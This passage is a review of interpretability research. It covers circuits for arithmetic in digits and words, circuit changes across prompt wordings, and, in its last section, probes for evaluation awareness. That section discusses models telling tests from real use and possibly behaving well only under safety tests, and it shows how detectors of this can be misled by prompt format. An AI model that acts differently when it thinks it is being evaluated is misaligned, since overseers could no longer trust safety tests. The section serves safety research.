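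This matters most in formats where the model is usually wrong. A circuit can account well for a model's correct answers but poorly for its errors. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits for the task in which GPT-2 must name the person who receives an object. Under one standard test, the circuits made the same choice as the model on 97 to 99% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11 to 42% of those it got wrong.

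Three of those four circuits came from methods designed to match the model's own outputs, so using those outputs as the target doesn't guarantee a circuit that explains the model's errors. Earlier researchers had assembled the fourth circuit by hand. In a follow-up, Zhang and colleagues restored omitted attention heads at selected positions in that circuit. On new prompts, this raised the circuit's agreement with the model's errors from 14% to 75% and barely affected the correct answers. De Varda and colleagues did not test whether their circuits reproduce the models' wrong answers.

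### When the digit circuit contributes little

For each word problem, de Varda and colleagues added up the attribution scores of the units in the digit circuit. This sum, called the problem's *loading* on the circuit, measures how much of the model's preference for its own answer comes from the units that matter most for sums in digits.

Problems that a model solved had higher loadings than those it failed. The median correlation between loading and success was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian, and it was significant in 12, 11 and 9 of the 13 models. Models almost never answered correctly when the loading was low but still made many mistakes when it was high, so a low loading predicts failure more reliably than a high one predicts success.

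This asymmetry arises partly because the models rarely solve word problems. In Italian, the median model fails on about 93% of them, so near-certain failure at low loading is less informative there than in English, where the median model solves over a third.

De Varda and colleagues describe a low loading as a failure to engage the digit circuit, but the invented example shows that the loading can also be low when the circuit is active and other units outweigh it. Suppose the digit circuit consists of A and C. When B is inactive and the model answers correctly, A and C account for the model's entire preference, so the loading is 1. When B is active and the model writes "sixty-four", only C's 2 points out of 5 count, so the loading drops to 0.4, even though A and C do the same thing in both cases.

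Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, give a reason to take the second possibility seriously. They gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and selected a set in which half its answers were wrong. One probe could read the first digit of the model's own answer from the last layers' states at the end of the problem, and another could read the first digit of the correct answer from the same states, each with over 90% accuracy. The probes were probably not doing the addition, because the numbers to be added were readable at layer 5, while the sum became readable only in much later layers. Sun and colleagues suspect that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the sum. In such cases the model has computed useful information about the sum but still writes the wrong number.

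### Tests of the digit circuit

De Varda and colleagues also ran exact activation patching, copying the digit circuit's activations from the original problem into the flipped one. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, recovery was higher on problems the model solved than on problems it got wrong, and the difference was significant in 32. Random units from the same layers were much worse at predicting success.

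They conclude that success depends causally on the digit circuit. The patch shows that these units influence the model's preference, but the size of that influence is only correlated with success across problems. The patch is also scored using the model's own answers, so it can't distinguish a circuit that is inactive from one that is active but outweighed. Showing that weak engagement causes the errors would require strengthening the circuit's engagement on failed problems and seeing the model get them right.

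Further tests on Llama 3.1 8B suggest that digits have no special role. De Varda and colleagues sampled problems so that the model solved 80% in every format, and each format's circuit then predicted success in every other format, with correlations between 0.26 and 0.53. A circuit extracted only from digit problems the model had failed did not predict success on word problems, but this may be because it came from 400 problems instead of 1,600 and was noisier. A circuit's usefulness for prediction seems to depend more on whether the model solved the problems than on whether they were written in digits. The researchers infer that all four formats draw on a common arithmetic circuit to different degrees.

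Even so, using the same units doesn't necessarily mean using the same procedure. A unit that responds to numbers between 60 and 70 could contribute to exact addition or to a rough estimate. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which algorithm the units carry out, or why overlap and success are correlated.

### Loading against probes and answer entropy

If loading predicts failure, a developer could use it to flag unreliable answers. De Varda and colleagues compared it with four other predictors, again only in Llama 3.1 8B. Two were probes trained on 2,000 digit problems to predict whether the model would be right. The others measured the model's confidence. One was the average log probability of its answer, and the other was the *entropy* of its first answer token,

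H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible tokens. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many.

The table gives the share of the variation in success that a regression with all five predictors credits to loading and to entropy.

| Format | Circuit loading | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
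| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as both probes in every format. The probes separated right from wrong answers in digits with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, but what they learned transferred poorly to words. A probe trained on solved and failed word problems might do better, but it would need labeled answers in each format. Loading needs no labeled answers, only a format in which the model is known to do well.

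Like loading, entropy needs no labels. It also takes much less compute and was the strongest predictor in all three formats. Loading still added some information that entropy lacked. It may also be more useful for diagnosis, because high entropy shows only that the model is unsure, while low loading also shows that its answer depends little on the units it normally uses for arithmetic.

### Repairing a failure with activations from another format

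Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tried to repair problems that the models had failed. They gave three Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters the same calculations as bare symbols, as Python code and as short word problems. The answer was always a single number token in digits, so the formats differed only in how they posed the problem.

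The researchers looked for MLP units that matter in all three formats, in the second half of the 8B model and at the decision token. For calculations the model solved as code or as a word problem but failed as bare symbols, they copied the activations of these units from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 top-ranked units per layer corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85% of the failed multiplications. Copying the same number of random units corrected almost none.

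The late units can therefore produce the right answer in the format that failed, if they receive the right activations. The output stage is probably not at fault, and the failure more likely arises in these units' activity or in the earlier processing that feeds them. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures come from different activation states of one circuit, not from different circuits.

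However, the copied activations may already contain the answer. In the 8B model, a probe could read the result at the decision token from about layer 19, and the copied units come from layer 16 onward. Copying "66" from a run that has computed it would correct the output even if the failed run never added the numbers properly. The experiment also doesn't cover sums with every number spelled out, where the output differs too.

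*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* compares digits with English number words, using attribution toward the correct answer. Llama 3.1 8B scored 96.0% in digits and 85.2% in words, a much smaller gap than in de Varda and colleagues' median results. This may be partly because only the first token of the answer counted, so a model that wrote "twenty-nine" instead of "twenty-seven" could still get credit.

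Llama retained 0.48 of its normal preference for the correct answer on word problems when only the digit circuit was left intact, almost as much as with the word problems' own circuit (0.51). This agrees with the other results, since the model solves most of these problems and successful runs seem to share parts. But Llama also retained 0.42 with only a circuit for spelling out an expression without calculating it, so much of what transfers is probably not arithmetic.

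### Computing a sum and checking one

A model can also compute a sum reliably but fail to detect someone else's mistake in it. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. This gap resembles the one between writing and choosing answers, but here the researchers looked for its source inside the models.

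In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and buys 8 more. The prompt includes a worked solution and ends with "The above reasoning is", which the model should complete with a word such as "valid" or "invalid". In one condition the solution contradicts itself: "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 13 apples." In another it repeats the error: "5 + 8 = 16. So Jane has 16 apples."

| Model | Computes 5 + 8 | Detects the contradiction | Detects the repeated error |
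|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100% | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B | 100% | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 100% | 89.5% | 41.0% |

For the two detection columns, the model also had to accept a matching correct solution, so always answering "valid" scores zero.

The last two columns use the same template and permitted answers, and Qwen 2.5 Math almost always rejects a solution that contradicts itself. It can evidently answer "invalid", so the output stage can't explain the drop between the columns. Something goes wrong before that stage when the two numbers agree.

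Bertolazzi and colleagues used attribution patching to trace the circuits for checking a solution and for computing the sum. The checking circuit lay mostly in the middle layers, at the position of the final number. It included *consistency heads*, attention heads that attend strongly from the digits of the final number to those of the earlier result when the two match. So the models seem to compare the two numbers in the text instead of redoing the sum.

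To test this, the researchers took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from a contradictory solution and copied them into a solution with a repeated error. All four models then detected many more errors, but changing random heads in the same way did not have this effect. The copied patterns were more than three times their natural strength, so the test shows that these heads can control the verdict, but not how much they contribute at normal strength.

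The circuit for computing the sum was mostly in higher layers, and linear probes could generally decode the correct result only there. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, the consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13. These heads can use only what earlier layers have produced, so their check can't use the correct sum, which becomes available around layer 20.

The researchers then made the sum available at an earlier layer. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they took the layer-22 state at the first digit of the stated result and added it to the layer-1 state at the second digit. After reading "5 + 8 = 1", the model is about to predict "3", so the added state probably carries the correct next digit to the early layers. Detection of repeated errors rose by about 81 percentage points, with no marked loss on contradictory solutions. Making the model answer "invalid" more often would not produce this gain,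 because the model also had to keep accepting correct solutions.

This is the most direct evidence in these arithmetic studies that a failure arises before the output stage, though the timing explanation doesn't fit all four models equally well. Phi-3 Mini and Qwen 2.5 Math both already have some information about the correct sum in their middle layers, yet Phi-3 Mini was the best at detecting repeated errors and Qwen 2.5 Math was the worst. The intervention brought only a modest gain in Llama, which Bertolazzi and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of their method. Another possible reason is that Llama encodes a two-digit number as one token, so it has no separate second digit to correct.

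The sums were also very easy, with two single-digit numbers and a result between 10 and 19. The models had to give their verdict immediately. A model that first writes out its calculation puts the correct sum into the text, where even its earliest layers can access it.

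## Rewording a task: whether the same components still do the work

Models use partly different circuits for digits and number words, which may be unsurprising because the notations differ. Rewording a task without changing the notation is a smaller change, and many circuit studies assume that it doesn't affect the circuit. Researchers average each component's importance over all the prompts for a task and report a single circuit. If the circuit changes with the wording, the average may describe none of the prompts well, and a component that seems responsible for the answer in one wording may contribute little in another.

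### One sentence in two name orders

Much of the evidence comes from indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A simple way to find the answer is to list the names, drop the one that appears twice and give the other. Researchers write A for the correct name and B for the repeated one, so the completed sentence has the order ABBA. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" has the same answer but the order BABA.

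In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for every prompt. To find why each attention head in a circuit attended to a particular token, they split the output of every earlier component into directions, then removed the most influential contributions until the head stopped attending to that token. Each connection in their circuits therefore records which component the information came from and which direction carried it.

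The prompts covered both name orders (ABBA and BABA) and 15 wordings, such as sentences starting with "While" or "Then". Franco and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly. They compared the circuits by Jaccard overlap, counting a connection as shared only if its direction also matched, and then grouped similar circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly by name order, and the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, they formed many small groups that corresponded to the wording.

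In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits for English, Spanish, French and Portuguese prompts grouped first by name order and then by language. In Gemma-2 2B, more closely related languages had more similar circuits. The correlation between circuit distance and syntactic distance was 0.80, but it was calculated from only six pairs of languages.

Separate circuits can still share heads. In GPT-2 Small, the same head in layer 9 moves the correct name to the output in both orders, but it receives different information in each. In the BABA prompts, four earlier heads mark the correct name with a signal that a language model labeled "second item in a parallel pair". In the ABBA prompts, the correct name comes first, so this signal can't identify it and the head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. These labels are rough, since only 63% of those in GPT-2 Small and 31% in Gemma-2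 2B fit the signal's strongest examples significantly better than random text.

### Templates with almost no connections in common

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) compared templates, which are sentence frames with slots for different words. In one of their tasks, the model must choose a singular or plural verb to match a noun. They took 1,000 prompts from many templates and used a refined form of attribution patching to find a circuit for each prompt.

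In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group shared many connections, but the Jaccard overlap between the groups was almost zero. Circuits also depended on the template in Pythia-160M, and this held for both models on indirect object identification and a task about comparing years. Wu and colleagues conclude that it may be impossible to find a complete circuit for a task, because people can phrase the task in endless ways. In one case, a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs encouraged singular verbs after they patched it from one sentence into another.

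Both templates test subject-verb agreement, but they may require different computations. After "The book from the tables", the model has to ignore the nearest noun and choose a singular verb. After "The books that the table", the verb has to agree with the nearest noun, as in "The books that the table holds". A model that always followed the nearest noun would get only the second template right. Different circuits for the two templates would therefore not necessarily mean that the model solves one problem in two ways.

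Wu and colleagues also tested whether models trained to have few nonzero weights use the same circuit for all templates. The overlap between templates rose as the models became sparser, but in one comparison the overlap between unrelated tasks rose by a similar amount. The overlap may have risen just because the models had fewer parts available.

### Whether a circuit works on another variant

A more direct test is to find a circuit on one variant of a task and run it on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, did this for 32 variants of four tasks in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The tasks were indirect object identification; addition; sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated string; and entity binding, in which it reads a list of boxes and their contents and must say what one box contains.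 Each circuit contained the 5% of the model's connections that ranked highest on average over 600 prompts. They counted a transfer as failed if the new variant's own circuit reproduced the model's behavior on that variant better than the transferred circuit did, by more than the expected noise.

| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
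| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 43 of the 136 pairs, or 32%. The success rate is higher when each direction is counted separately, at 172 of 272 attempts, or 63%. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so it affects the overall rates more than the other three tasks do.

Some of the variants also change more than the wording, by adding a third person to the story, replacing names with single letters, or asking about a different item in the list. In Qwen, a circuit for the first item in an entity-binding prompt had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts (1 means it fully matches the model), but only 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the harder variant may use all the components that the easier one uses, plus others.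 In Llama, for example, a circuit from sums of three numbers also worked for sums of two, but a circuit from sums of two did not work for sums of three.

Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard overlap in connections was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that transferred neither way. Two random circuits of this size would overlap by about 0.03, so even the pairs that failed to transfer shared many connections.

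A faithful circuit can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues traced one circuit in Llama from an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, while the circuit traced from addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 15% came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the entity-binding circuit and 28% from both. A researcher who mistook the mixed prompts for a single task could not detect the error from the mixed circuit's scores.

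The researchers therefore propose grouping prompts by which connections matter for each one, then tracing a circuit for each group. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping mostly separated the two variants without using their labels. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

### Attention heads that name the task

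Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, report much more sharing between prompts. They compared instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that only give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". When Llama 3.1 8B had to name the opposites of the same words, its accuracy varied by up to a factor of four between prompts.

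Yang and colleagues used vocabulary projection on the outputs of single attention heads and found some, which they call *lexical task heads*, whose top words describe the task instead of giving the answer. For both prompts about Japan, one head in layer 16 favored "cities". For "The company that produces Mini E is", the same head favored "companies". A head qualifies if, in at least 10% of the prompts of one style, at least one of its ten top tokens is on a list of words for the task.

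Across 17 simple tasks in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of their lexical task heads, counting only heads active in prompts that led to correct answers. To test whether the heads also function the same way, Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' activations over many prompts, scaled them up and inserted them into a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Activations from instructions and from examples had similar effects, recovering 10% to 90% of performance, depending on the task. Activations from prompts about a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have this effect, even though the two tasks share some of the heads.

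The 73% covers only heads that express the task in recognizable words. Earlier studies of *function vectors*, another kind of task representation, found mostly different heads for instructions and examples. The wide range in recovery also suggests that lexical task heads are only part of how the model represents a task.

### The Bluesmobile example

Yang and colleagues use the same heads to explain failures. In one task, the model is given the name of a product and should name the company that makes it. For "Bluesmobile", the police car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, the expected answer is "Dodge", but the model sometimes gives the film's title. The researchers suggest that the model has learned which company made the car, but the signal to name the company is too weak to overcome the association with the film.

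Ambiguous examples can also strengthen a competing task. In the prompt "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the second example fits both "name the producer" and "name the country", because Hwasong-6 is a North Korean missile. The model answered "America". Ambiguous prompts activated fewer heads for the producer task, and activated them less strongly, than prompts with a clear example such as "Gmail: Google". They also made heads for the country task more active.

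This comparison doesn't show that the country heads caused the wrong answer. Testing that would require suppressing them and checking whether "Dodge" returns. The evidence for a weak task signal is stronger. In failed prompts, Yang and colleagues replaced the activations of the lexical task heads with their average from successful prompts. Scaling up this average corrected some of the failures, and the heads that retrieve the correct answer contributed more to its logit. Because the average comes from many different questions, it should represent the task rather than any particular answer.

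When rewording the prompt fixes a failure, the model can evidently retrieve the answer and output it. The failure with the original wording occurs before retrieval, when the model identifies which fact the prompt requires.

### Turning a completion into a question

A related study, *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu et al., 2024), uses prompts that contradict a fact the model knows, such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". Whether "Google" is a mistake depends on how one reads "Redefine", so the test measures the balance between recall and copying more than it measures accuracy.

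Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the study but changed the second sentence to the question "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". This keeps the false statement but makes it harder for the model to answer by repeating the sentence. They also tested an intervention from the original study, which makes two heads that suppress copying attend five times as strongly to the false word. The table shows GPT-2 Small's answers.

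| Prompt | Attention in the two heads | Fact | False word | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | normal | 304 | 5,794 | 0 |
| Completion | five times normal | 2,722 | 3,177 | 199 |
| Question | normal | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Question | five times normal | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

The share of factual answers rose from 5% with completions to 50% with questions. The two sets of prompts are not identical, because Dotsinski and colleagues kept only the items in each set where the model gave one of the two answers, but this is unlikely to explain such a large change. In Pythia 6.9B, the false word had the higher average logit in completions, while the fact did in questions. Llama 3.1 8B changed the least.

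The same two heads affected the balance between copying and recall in both formats, so the question did not replace the whole mechanism. It seems to have weakened copying, which made recall more likely. But in the question format, the intervention mostly turned false answers into answers that were neither the fact nor the false word, so suppressing copying is not the same as strengthening recall.

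The choice of prompts also affected where the fact seemed to be. The original study located factual information in GPT-2 mainly at the subject, here "iPhone". Over half of its prompts for that model concerned vehicles, computers and electronics, and many of the products had names that contain the answer, such as "Honda Aviator". In prompts about arts and entertainment, where the subject rarely reveals the answer, Dotsinski and colleagues found no strong signal for the fact at the subject. The intervention on the two heads also worked less well outside those technical topics.

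### Why the amounts of sharing differ

The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Suppose one wording uses the connections X→Z and Y→Z between three heads, and another uses X→Y and Y→Z. Both wordings use the same heads, an overlap of 1, but they share only one of the three connections, an overlap of 0.33. If the signals on the shared connection also differ, the measure used by Franco and colleagues gives 0. A count of heads, like the one by Yang and colleagues, would not detect the differences in connections or signals.

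Li and Subramani show how much the unit matters even without a change of wording. For six tasks in five models, they found the top 10% of components for each prompt, and defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half the prompts. They then measured reuse as the share of each prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

reuse = average of |task circuit ∩ prompt circuit| / |prompt circuit|.

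With attention heads and MLP blocks as the units, the median reuse was 88.6%. With individual MLP units, it was 3.9%.

High reuse doesn't mean that the components are specific to the task. Removing a task's own heads and blocks lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's. When individual units were removed instead, the difference was 29.4 points. In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLP blocks. Two wordings could therefore share most of their large components because almost every task needs them. The sharing that Yang and colleagues found is more informative, because the heads' outputs change with the task and stay similar across wordings.

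Averaging over prompts probably explains another part of the disagreement. Connections that matter for only a few prompts tend to drop out of an average, which makes averaged circuits look more alike. Rai and colleagues averaged and found overlaps near 0.5, while Wu and colleagues compared single prompts and found almost no overlap between their two groups. The studies also used different models, templates and circuit sizes, so averaging can't explain the whole gap.

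Franco and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both looked for shared components among correct answers and still reached different results, so the difference between correct and failed answers explains less of their disagreement. A model can succeed with two different circuits, so finding a different circuit for a new wording does not explain why the model fails on it. Explaining the failure requires comparing successes with failures, as Yang and colleagues did, and as de Varda and colleagues did for sums written in digits and in words.

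### The corrupted prompt as part of the task

Circuits also depend on the corrupted prompt, the altered version that supplies the replacement activations. Wu and colleagues define the behavior that a circuit must reproduce as

Q = M(clean) − M(corrupted),

where M is, for example, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Changing the corrupted prompt changes Q, and with it the task, even if the clean prompt stays the same. Miller and colleagues had argued in 2024 that what a circuit has to do depends on how researchers replace the activations outside it.

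Wu and colleagues corrupt prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" by replacing the second "John" with a new name, such as "Charlie". The corrupted prompt repeats no name, so a component that detects repetition behaves differently in the two runs, and patching can find it. If the second "John" were replaced with "Mary" instead, both prompts would contain a repeated name, and patching would miss a component that signals only that some name occurs twice. This replacement would also turn an ABBA prompt into a BABA prompt, so in GPT-2 Small the comparison would mix the two name orders for which Franco and colleagues found separate circuits.

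The usual faithfulness score divides the circuit's Q by the full model's Q, so it becomes unstable, like the recovery ratio, when the model barely distinguishes the two prompts. Wu and colleagues found that most extremely poor scores on single prompts had this cause. A format in which the model nearly fails is likely to produce many such prompts, so a circuit from another format could appear to fail there even if its output stays close to the model's.

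The choice of corrupted prompt can't explain all the differences between wordings, because Franco and colleagues used no corrupted prompts and still found that the circuits changed.

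## Evaluation awareness: a probe that may be reading the prompt's format

A linear probe depends on its training examples, just as a circuit depends on the corrupted prompt. If all examples of one class share a format, the probe may detect the format instead of the property it is supposed to measure. This problem affects research on *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. A model with this ability could behave well only during safety tests, so researchers look for signs of the ability in the model's activations.

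### Probes for being tested

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, looked for such a signal in Llama 3.3 70B. They didn't want to rely on asking the model, because a question about tests may itself suggest a test. They built their preferred probe from pairs of short dialogues. In one pair, the user asks whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, and the reply is "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. The probe is the average difference between the activations at the two answers:

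v = mean(h_test) − mean(h_deploy),

where "deploy" stands for *deployment*, meaning ordinary use. To score a new prompt, the researchers measured how far each token's activation points along v and averaged the results.

The probe distinguished testing prompts from deployment prompts in a standard dataset with an AUC of 0.816. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.584 and the number of special characters gave 0.598, so Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the probe was not simply exploiting spurious correlations.

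Those baselines cover only two surface features. Researchers usually take evaluation prompts from benchmarks and deployment prompts from collections of real chats, and these sources also differ in layout, topic and tone. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests were often more structured, and that it misclassified some users' math questions as tests.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts stating that the model is talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer in all six models. But they tested it on benchmark prompts and real chats, so differences in format could still have contributed to the score.

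### Crossing purpose with format

In March 2026, Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated purpose from format by assembling prompts for all four combinations.

| Format | Evaluation | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style | questions from MMLU and two science and math benchmarks | real chat messages that a language model rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured problems |
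| Casual | opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a reasoning benchmark | users' first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

The usual comparison includes only evaluation prompts written like benchmarks and deployment prompts written casually. For example, a hypothetical probe that detects only a benchmark layout might be tested on 100 prompts of each kind.

| Prompts | Probe's label | Correct |
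|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style evaluation | evaluation | 100 |
| Casual deployment | deployment | 100 |
| Benchmark-style deployment | evaluation | 0 |
| Casual evaluation | deployment | 0 |

The probe is perfect on the usual comparison and always wrong on the other two kinds of prompt. Ordinary training does nothing to prevent this. Let f be 1 for a benchmark format and 0 for a casual one, and let e be 1 for evaluation and 0 for deployment. A linear probe's score is then

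w₁f + w₂e.

In the usual training data, f equals e for every prompt, so only the sum of the weights matters. Weights of 4 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 0 and 4. Training tends to favor whichever signal is stronger in the activations.

Devbunova trained logistic probes on the hidden state of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct at the last token, at ten of the layers from 8 to 31. She trained the standard probe on 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 real chats of similar length, and a second probe on 80% of the prompts of all four kinds, holding back the rest for testing. The table shows how often each probe classified prompts as "evaluation" at layer 24.

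| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Benchmark-style deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The standard probe behaves almost exactly like the hypothetical one, and the figures are nearly the same at the other reported layers. Rewriting the chats in a formal tone without changing their layout left the share of "evaluation" answers near zero. The probe therefore responds to the template more than to formal language.

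Devbunova concludes that standard probe training cannot isolate evaluation awareness, but does not claim that models lack it. The result doesn't directly refute Nguyen and colleagues, because their preferred probe was trained on matched dialogues instead of benchmarks and chats. It shows why a probe's success on benchmarks and chats is weak evidence that it detects evaluation awareness.

### What the stand-in prompts leave open

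The casual evaluation prompts are the weakest part of the design. An opening line from MuTual, without the rest of the dialogue, may look like ordinary conversation. The standard probe classifies all these lines as deployment, but they may contain nothing that would let the model recognize a test.

Conversely, a user's chat request rewritten with four lettered options looks like a test, and a model could reasonably classify it as one. Devbunova's labels record where a prompt came from, so they can differ from how the model classifies it, which is what evaluation awareness concerns.

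Models may therefore recognize tests partly by their format. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked models to explain why they classified a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. Formatting and artificial-looking details made up over 90% of the reasons given by models below 5 billion parameters, compared with about 60% for models near 12 billion. These explanations may not reflect how the models actually classified the prompts. But if models do use format this way, a probe for evaluation awareness should respond to it too.

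The second probe may also have succeeded simply by learning to recognize which collection a prompt came from, since its test prompts came from the same four collections as its training prompts. All the deployment prompts, and none of the evaluation prompts, originated in ShareGPT. The probe classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks outside its training data as deployment. Either it had not learned to detect evaluations in general, or the model did not recognize these prompts as tests.

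Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tried to label prompts by whether the model takes them for tests. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to include the symbol § in its answer when it does. The trained model marked 99.7% of MMLU questions but only 18.9% of a set of multiple-choice safety questions, so lettered options alone were evidently not enough to trigger the symbol. It marked 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, but 94.3% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. The symbol therefore doesn't depend only on the format of the question.

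None of ten probes built on the original model reliably predicted the symbol. Some may have failed because the extra training changed the model's activations. The symbol is also an imperfect label, because part of that training used benchmark prompts with the symbol and real chats without it. This could have taught the model the same association between tests and format that skewed the standard probe's results.

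### Replies that reuse the crossed prompts

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Devbunova's prompts to other open models and asked them which ones were evaluations. The best AUC in 32 runs was 0.622. Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 0.676 on ordinary transcripts but only 0.508, about chance, on the crossed prompts. The models' own answers seem to depend heavily on format, as the standard probe's do.

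The researchers then tested probes built from matched dialogues in ten Gemma models. At the best layer, the AUC ranged from 0.63 to 0.75. A format-only probe would score about 0.5 if both formats were equally common in each class, so these probes may detect something more. But averaged over all layers, the AUC was only 0.46 to 0.60, and choosing the best layer after seeing the results inflates the score. The highest AUC, 0.75, came from layer 2 of Gemma 3 4B, before most of the model's processing.

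One SAE feature in Gemma 3 1B tracks prompt format but could be mistaken for a sign of evaluation awareness. Its average activation was 23.1 on evaluation prompts and 15.9 on deployment prompts. But it stayed below 3 on benchmark-style prompts and reached about 45 on casual ones, whether their purpose was evaluation or deployment.

Nayan and colleagues also argue that rewording a prompt can make a model answer incorrectly without disrupting its internal representation. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, accuracy at identifying evaluations fell from 58% to 34%, while a probe trained on the original prompts kept an AUC of at least 0.98. But the changes behind these figures only added instructions before or after the prompt, so any wording the probe relied on was still there. Two of the three additions also told the model that it was being tested, which gave it a reason to answer "evaluation".

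If a probe detects surface features, the layer where it performs best may also be misleading. In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) found that the best layer in Qwen 2.5 moved from near the end of the network in the 1.5B and 3B models to near the beginning in the 14B and 32B models. Manek cautiously suggests that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt.

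The 14B result fits poorly with that suggestion. Its reported best depth corresponds to the first of 48 layers, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. Before the first attention step, the activation at an answer letter depends only on the letter itself, so a probe built from those activations can't contain any information about evaluations. The probe still had an AUC of 0.754, probably because the two classes of prompt differ in vocabulary.

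### Control tasks and selectivity

A common check on probes addresses a different problem, which is that a powerful classifier might learn a task by itself even if the model's activations don't represent the property of interest. To detect this, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) trains probes on random labels as well as real ones.

Suppose the real task is to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. In the control task, each distinct word gets a random label and keeps it throughout the text, so "cat" might always count as a verb and "run" always as an adjective. A probe can succeed only by memorizing which label belongs to which word. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

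selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. Suppose one probe scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones, while another scores 96% and 71%. The first has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its high accuracy may come from memorization, while the second has a selectivity of 25 points. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy at part-of-speech tagging.

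Selectivity may also be low because the model's activations make the words easy to identify, which is all the control task requires. This may explain why a probe in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reached 74% accuracy on random labels, although other tests suggested that it had little capacity to learn by itself.

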